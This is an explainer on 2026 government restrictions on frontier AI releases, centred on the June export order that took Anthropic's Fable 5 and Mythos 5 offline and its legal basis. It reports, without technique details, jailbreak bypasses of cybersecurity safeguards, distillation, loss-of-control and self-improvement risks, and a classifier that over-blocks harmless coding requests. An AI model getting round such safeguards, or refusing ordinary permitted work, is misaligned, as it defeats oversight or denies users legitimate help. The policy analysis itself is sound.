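# Government restrictions on frontier AI releases, and whether licensing or moratoria could slow self-improving AI

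## Frontier models, their release, and AI that helps build AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). In the United States, these companies long decided for themselves when to release a model. In 2026 the federal government began to intervene. An export control order took two Anthropic models offline, officials asked for staggered releases, and developers began submitting models to a voluntary government review. Meanwhile, models were doing a growing share of the companies' own research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

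Restricting a release and slowing research are separate aims. A company can use a new model in its own research for weeks or months before releasing it to customers, and can keep using it even if it is never released.

### The life of a model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Most of what a government can stop at a given moment depends on who has the file.

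| Stage | Who can use the model | What a government could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Nobody; only small experimental models exist | The experiments, or the supply of chips for them |
| Training | Researchers who test unfinished versions | The training run and everything after it |
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and the AI agents they run | The internal use, and any release |
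| Outside testing | The same, plus chosen testers | Further internal use, and any release |
| Limited release | The same, plus selected organisations | Wider release; the selected organisations' access |
| General release | Any customer | Continued access, because the developer still holds the weights |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | New official downloads, but not the copies already made |

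OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses three broader stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through most of the finer stages in early 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the dates.

Outsiders can see little of the research stage, when staff run small experiments to choose a model's design, data and training method. Training is easier to notice because a frontier run ties up a large cluster of chips. Laws therefore often set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before starting. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saved successive snapshots of it, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

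Early signs in training pointed to a large jump in ability. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In practice these stages overlap. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the system card on the final snapshot, after employees had started using earlier ones, and it found some problems in its safety processes only after that internal use.

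Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's maker) in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

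Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it released a successor on 9 June. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described the successor as the first model of that tier for the general public. The launch shows why "release" needs a careful definition, because Anthropic sold one model under two names. Any customer could use Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on this one's answers) and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A rule that forbids releasing "the model" would cover both products, while a rule against putting dangerous capabilities in public hands might cover only Fable 5, or neither, depending on how well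 the safeguards work.

Customers of Fable 5 send requests to servers that run the model and never receive its weights, so its developer can cut off their access. A developer can't do this to people who have downloaded published weights. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, users around the world downloaded them, and no later order to DeepSeek could have retrieved the copies.

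### Review, licensing, moratorium and recall

Pre-release review means government testing of a model before release, whether or not the government can block that release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a brief window to test Fable 5 and made progress towards a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round the safeguards. Anthropic disclosed this in its announcement of the model's release. A review without a veto can inform the release decision, but the developer still makes it. Such a review can also depend on the developer's goodwill. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted one specialist who said testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side."

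Under licensing, an activity is forbidden until an authority approves it. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, which Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* typically takes seven to eight years in the American or European system. If the authority does nothing, a developer under licensing has to wait, whereas under review it can go ahead. Amodei's proposal for AI falls between review and licensing. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

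A moratorium bans an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Unlike licensing, it doesn't let a single developer earn an exemption by showing that its model is safe. For example, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, work would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition with China permits.

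Recall withdraws a model after release. The export control order of June 2026 had this effect, although it was not called a recall. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. Recall is the only one of these instruments that can address harm that appears once customers have the model, but it does not work for models with open weights.

Each of these restrictions can apply at more than one stage. A licence might be required for training or only for sale, and a moratorium might pause large training runs but leave finished models in use. The effect of a restriction therefore depends more on which activity it covers than on whether it is called a licence or a moratorium.

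### From partial automation to self-improvement

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do AI research and engineering. It comes in degrees and is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's staff first copied short snippets of code from a chatbot, then used agents that edited whole files, and then agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

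Writing code is the easier part of AI research to hand over to AI. Anthropic found that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remained in choosing which problems deserve work. In an April 2026 experiment that falls between these two, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described similar steps when he set internal goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

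Companies also set thresholds along this scale. Anthropic's safety policy has one at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one year. In April, the company judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case of AI helping to build AI. In the strict sense, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, and people no longer supply a necessary step. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet". In November Amodei still treated full self-improvement as something to prevent, listing speed limits against it among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported one well-placed insider's estimate, from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, of a more than 60% chance that a model will fully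 train its successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic acknowledges in its own paper that the trend could stall for lack of research judgement, chips or electricity, though it thinks this unlikely.

Public debate often blurs the two ideas. The same Axios article used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that only contributes to faster AI research. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei's September essay also described it as already happening across the industry. That is true in the loose sense, and a law against self-improvement in that sense would ban much of every leading developer's current work. A law against the strict kind would have to identify in advance a condition that nobody has yet observed.

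### Why a rule on release may miss self-improvement

In an early definition, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2025) described internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Such a model is finished enough to do useful work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal with external use. Staff may run versions that comply with any request, and they may give a model access to private code or let it launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. A release also gives outsiders evidence, such as user complaints and independent tests, while internal use gives them none unless the company chooses to disclose it.

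The period of internal use varies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. The exact length is unknown for most recent models.

In March 2026, before the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as with no AI at all. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and it attributes the model's own unusually large advance to causes other than AI-accelerated research. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how much research sped up, but good evidence that Anthropic's research teams were already using the model. A government ban on the April release would have kept Mythos Preview from the partners but not from Anthropic's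 researchers.

Release rules control who outside the company gets a model, while self-improvement happens through internal use. A policy's effect on self-improvement therefore depends on whether it covers work inside the developer and whether it would slow that work. Most existing rules borrow from product regulation, in which duties begin when goods reach the market. Regulators of other hazardous industries step in earlier. Kwon and Casper point to the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants and to drug trials, whose protocols the regulator sees before testing starts. Some AI laws mention internal use, but the coverage is uneven. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes how internal use fits into the European Union's main AI law as an open question.

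Release rules could even widen the gap. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because selling them also helps competitors. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that it will probably be too late to intervene by the time an AI capable of seizing control is due for release, and that delaying earlier releases leaves the public less able to understand what developers have. However, release rules still keep dangerous tools from hackers, and they may slow research indirectly by reducing the sales that help pay for computing power.

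METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made the case for acting earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argued that internal use can carry unacceptable risks and that even storing a powerful model exposes it to theft. By September 2026, OpenAI, a leading developer, had accepted part of this argument. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

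### History to 2025

The main proposals predate the events of 2026. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading laboratory paused. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing by an independent body, but Congress did not enact it.

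President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was milder. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national security, to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Developers didn't need approval to train or release a model. But because the reporting duty applied to training, it could begin before a model existed. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

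At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Amodei, who had mixed feelings about the bill, later explained that Anthropic favoured transparency then because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rigid rules might miss the important ones. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and transparency laws followed in California in September and in New York in December. Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced a bill for federal risk evaluation in September 2025. Kwon and Casper read the bill to mean that enforcement would begin only when a developer released a system outside the company.

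## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which runs the country's export controls, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. That night, Anthropic shut both models down for every customer. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) called the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

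### Project Glasswing

The dispute grew out of Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos Preview two months earlier. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic said it was keeping the model off general sale because of its hacking ability, and that it expected similar models to reach less careful people before long. The company had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

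Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders scan and repair their own code before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It hoped to sell models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

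By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It wrote in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Seven days later it judged its safeguards strong enough and released Fable 5.

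The growing list of foreign partners worried American security officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing on reporting by The Washington Post. The administration had approved a list of 111 additional organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls.

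Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company is fighting in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Officials denied any connection between the order and the earlier dispute.

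### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, for Glasswing partners. Anthropic reported at the launch that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of searching, but warned that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch an attacker before any large-scale misuse. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

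Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found prompts that got past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

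According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The models stayed up. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without making a public rule.

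Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or provide it to a foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States. Export officials treat access by a foreign national on American soil as a "deemed export". The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers access to a model that stays on American servers, but Anthropic complied.

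The order applied to foreigners, so American customers could lawfully have kept both models. But Anthropic had never needed to know its users' citizenship and had no reliable way to check it in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

### What set off the order

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as the bypass. One said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get the company to pull Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that a fix or a pause would have averted the order. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". David Sacks, an investor who advises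 Trump on technology, said that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. Fortune (2026) relayed a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei directly he was making a bad decision.

Anthropic objected to the process and disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models on such grounds, no frontier developer could release anything new.

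Anthropic published a fuller comparison on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's report had described one case in which Fable 5 went beyond finding flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

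Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

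This evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what the bypass exposed, but the officials still had reason for concern. Only safeguards separated a product open to anyone from one that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general sale, and the company admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic dismissed the warning too quickly, because accounts of the Friday calls come from unnamed sources or interested parties.

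The bypass cannot explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and so had nothing to bypass. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that his letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. An official gave a third reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could repair a classifier, but that would not secure government networks or settle which foreign companies belonged in Glasswing. Together with the earlier quarrel over partners, the inclusion of Mythos 5 suggests that officials also wanted to control who received the model.

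In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of its finding and whether it had followed the required interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions on both points at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he testified that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval.

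Kessler also told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers later tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems at odds with an order prompted by a weakness in the original safeguards, though CAISI may have judged the safeguards as a whole rather than the single gap that Amazon found.

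### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current models. Talks had stalled by Tuesday. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a framework for judging how serious a bypass was. Herrera and Nolan described the framework as part of a possible deal to restore access.

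Anthropic later outlined such a framework, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that unlocked only what weaker models could already do would score low on the first criterion.

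The government restored the more powerful product first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for four more days. This makes some sense if officials cared most about who had access to the model, because they could name the users of Mythos 5 but not those of a public product.

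| Period in 2026 | Customers of Fable 5 | Customers of Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | Glasswing partners | No licence needed |
| 12–26 June | None | None | Licence needed for both models |
| 26–30 June | None | Approved US organisations | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| From 1 July | Anyone | Approved US organisations; talks continued on other partners | No licence needed |

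Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). His formal letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms remain secret, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

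Anthropic described its side of the settlement in more detail, saying it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It promised to give designated government partners early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. As Anthropic describes them, these promises concern releases, misuse and security research, and none limits the training of new models or their use in the company's own AI research.

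The order also gave the government leverage over other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process Trump had set up on 2 June.

### What customers and defenders lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". They had less than four days to use it before the shutdown, and Opus 4.8 remained available as a substitute. This limited the harm to most customers, although some businesses had started to depend on Fable 5. One of them, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and sued to overturn the order. Spencer Fane points out that commercial contracts often give credits for short outages and a right to terminate after long ones, but an 18-day suspension falls between the two. The government had not consulted these customers or given them notice.

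The order still affected programmers after it ended. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which made the restored product slightly less useful. The classifier protects against a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, offered attackers nothing new.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant to help. Axios reported that losing the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. American organisations on the approved list waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners and other American ones. The practical loss is uncertain, because partners could have gone back to Mythos Preview if Anthropic still offered it to them. Anthropic had said that its other models were unaffected, which would include Mythos Preview,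 and it rated Mythos 5 as comparable to the older model or somewhat stronger. Anthropic had also written on 2 June that defenders were now held back by checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than by finding them. A short interruption in finding flaws would matter less to a partner that already had a backlog of repairs.

### Whether the order slowed Anthropic's research

Unlike most restrictions on release, this one restricted the developer's own staff. Foreign employees needed a licence to use the two models at work, wherever they were based. DW cited a New York Times report that the order could affect staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain. Axios reported that employees felt the effects "immediately", because many foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. This report is the most direct evidence of disruption, but it comes from the first day and doesn't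 measure lost work.

Anthropic did not say on 12 June or 30 June how many employees had lost access, whether its American staff kept using the models, or whether any research project had slipped. Several features of the order suggest that its effect was small. Its bar on foreign staff using Mythos 5 lasted two weeks. It covered two finished models and did not restrict training runs, experiments or computing power. Foreign researchers could still use Opus 4.8 and probably Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's research staff had credited with large gains in output in March. Development continued, and by early October the company was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, though it might have gone faster without the order.

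The order may also have indirectly taken people or chips away from Anthropic's other research. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and promised computing power to government projects. It gave no figures for how much any of these took away from other research.

Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, had suggested that people worried about existential risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected it to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. Both were speculating within hours of the shutdown, and the later evidence confirms neither prediction. A bar on foreign staff that lasted many months, or covered every frontier model a developer had, could plausibly slow its research by keeping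 part of the workforce from its best tools. The June restriction was too short, and the substitutes too good, to test this.

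## Legal powers the US government already has to restrict a model

No federal statute gives an official a general power to forbid the release of an AI model. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic, and the Pentagon used procurement law. Congress wrote both kinds of law for other purposes. Judges have ruled on the Pentagon's measures, but no court is known to have tested the legal theory behind Commerce's June export order.

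### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs American exports of civilian products with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter can usually check public lists of products, countries and buyers to find out whether it needs a licence. BIS can also require a licence for a particular transaction outside these lists by sending the company a private "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary rule.

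BIS had sent such letters for years before it wrote to Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it has fairly regularly sent them to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, naming Chinese customers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions often followed. Nvidia received letters as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

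Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes him as requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. Together with the later letter exempting a list of approved organisations, this created a licensing system for a single company.

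### The grounds Commerce cited

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The main difficulty is procedural. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress read section 4817(b)(2)(B) as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler's testimony that "is informed" letters need no interagency approval may be true in general, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce can use one to skip the steps attached to section 4817. The word "interim" helps Commerce, since a temporary control would be of little use if it had to wait for the full process, but it also makes section 4817(b)(1) a weak basis for permanent controls.

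The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person in every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. He did not mention cybersecurity either, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, although officials' public complaints were about a cybersecurity bypass.

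An order limited to users in the listed countries would have been much easier to defend. Commerce could reply that Anthropic can't tell who is behind a foreign account, so only a worldwide requirement would keep the models from Chinese or Russian intelligence. But a foreign agency could also hide behind an American account, and the actual order left Americans free to use both models.

Either ground works only if the model is an item that export law covers and if giving someone access to it is an export.

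### Whether a prompt and an answer amount to an export

When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and the lawyer receives only text. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what one thinks has crossed the border.

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls "the actual technology item itself". Sending the weights to Toronto would be an ordinary export. Giving them to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export, because the regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review suggests that Congress has in effect accepted this rule by leaving it in place.

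However, an export control on the weights would not affect ordinary customers. It would mostly affect the developer's foreign staff, who Rozenshtein warns could include researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce also has no general control on weights in force. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation of January 2025, extended controls to them, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

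Export law also treats source code, which programmers write and read, differently from object code, which computers run. Showing source code to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export under the deemed-export rule, but the regulations exclude object code from that rule. A foreign national in the country can therefore receive a finished program without a licence even where its source code would need one.

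BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still has them on its website. BIS added in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5's users never see its weights, design or code, so Harvard Law Review considers it a "considerable stretch" to treat their access as a release.

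Commerce's best argument may be distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. If a rival can do this, access to the model starts to look like a transfer of it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

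Harvard Law Review compares a model's outputs to object code. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, with much effort, yet the regulations don't treat handing over object code as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic says that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by distillation, so the risk is more than theoretical. But distillation takes a massive number of questions, so the risk could justify limits on bulk use or suspicious accounts, though hardly a ban on a single question from a lawyer in Toronto.

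Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. This theory fits the government's stated fears better than the others. However, Lutnick's letter named the models, not a category of answer, and he did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. To justify a ban on all access, the government would also have to assume that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, so the legal argument would depend on the disputed evidence about Amazon's bypass.

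Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", and more so than its authority for the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. He wrote this on 15 June, a day before the text of Lutnick's letter became public, and he too doubted that remote use was an export. The case against Commerce looks stronger under the existing rules, because Commerce would have to persuade a court either to depart from the department's own published opinions or to adopt a theory about the model's answers that Lutnick did not set out.

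Congress has considered closing this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign persons who use controlled American technology over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power today. That is reasonable evidence, though Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

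### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic could have made these arguments in court but chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech, the customer with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to vacate the order. Legion also asked the court to restore its access while the case continued, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026).

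According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the filing. There is no known ruling in the case. Since Legion has regained access, a judge might dismiss the claim as moot. Legion could respond that the dispute is still live because Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement.

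### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. It covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, so using it doesn't require settling what counts as a release. The Treasury Department already uses the act to bar some cloud services for Russia, which is a partial precedent for a sanctions order that would stop American developers from serving customers in a hostile country.

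Unlike export law, the act has an exception, the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials" such as books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, an AI model and its answers arguably qualify, and Legion made the same argument in its complaint. The exception fits a chatbot's written answer well, but it less obviously fits an AI agent that breaks into a network on its user's behalf. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it could not simply copy what Commerce did in June.

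Trump could also use Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology and its supply chain. According to Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor fit for Anthropic's models because it targets imports. It would make more sense against a Chinese model offered to American users.

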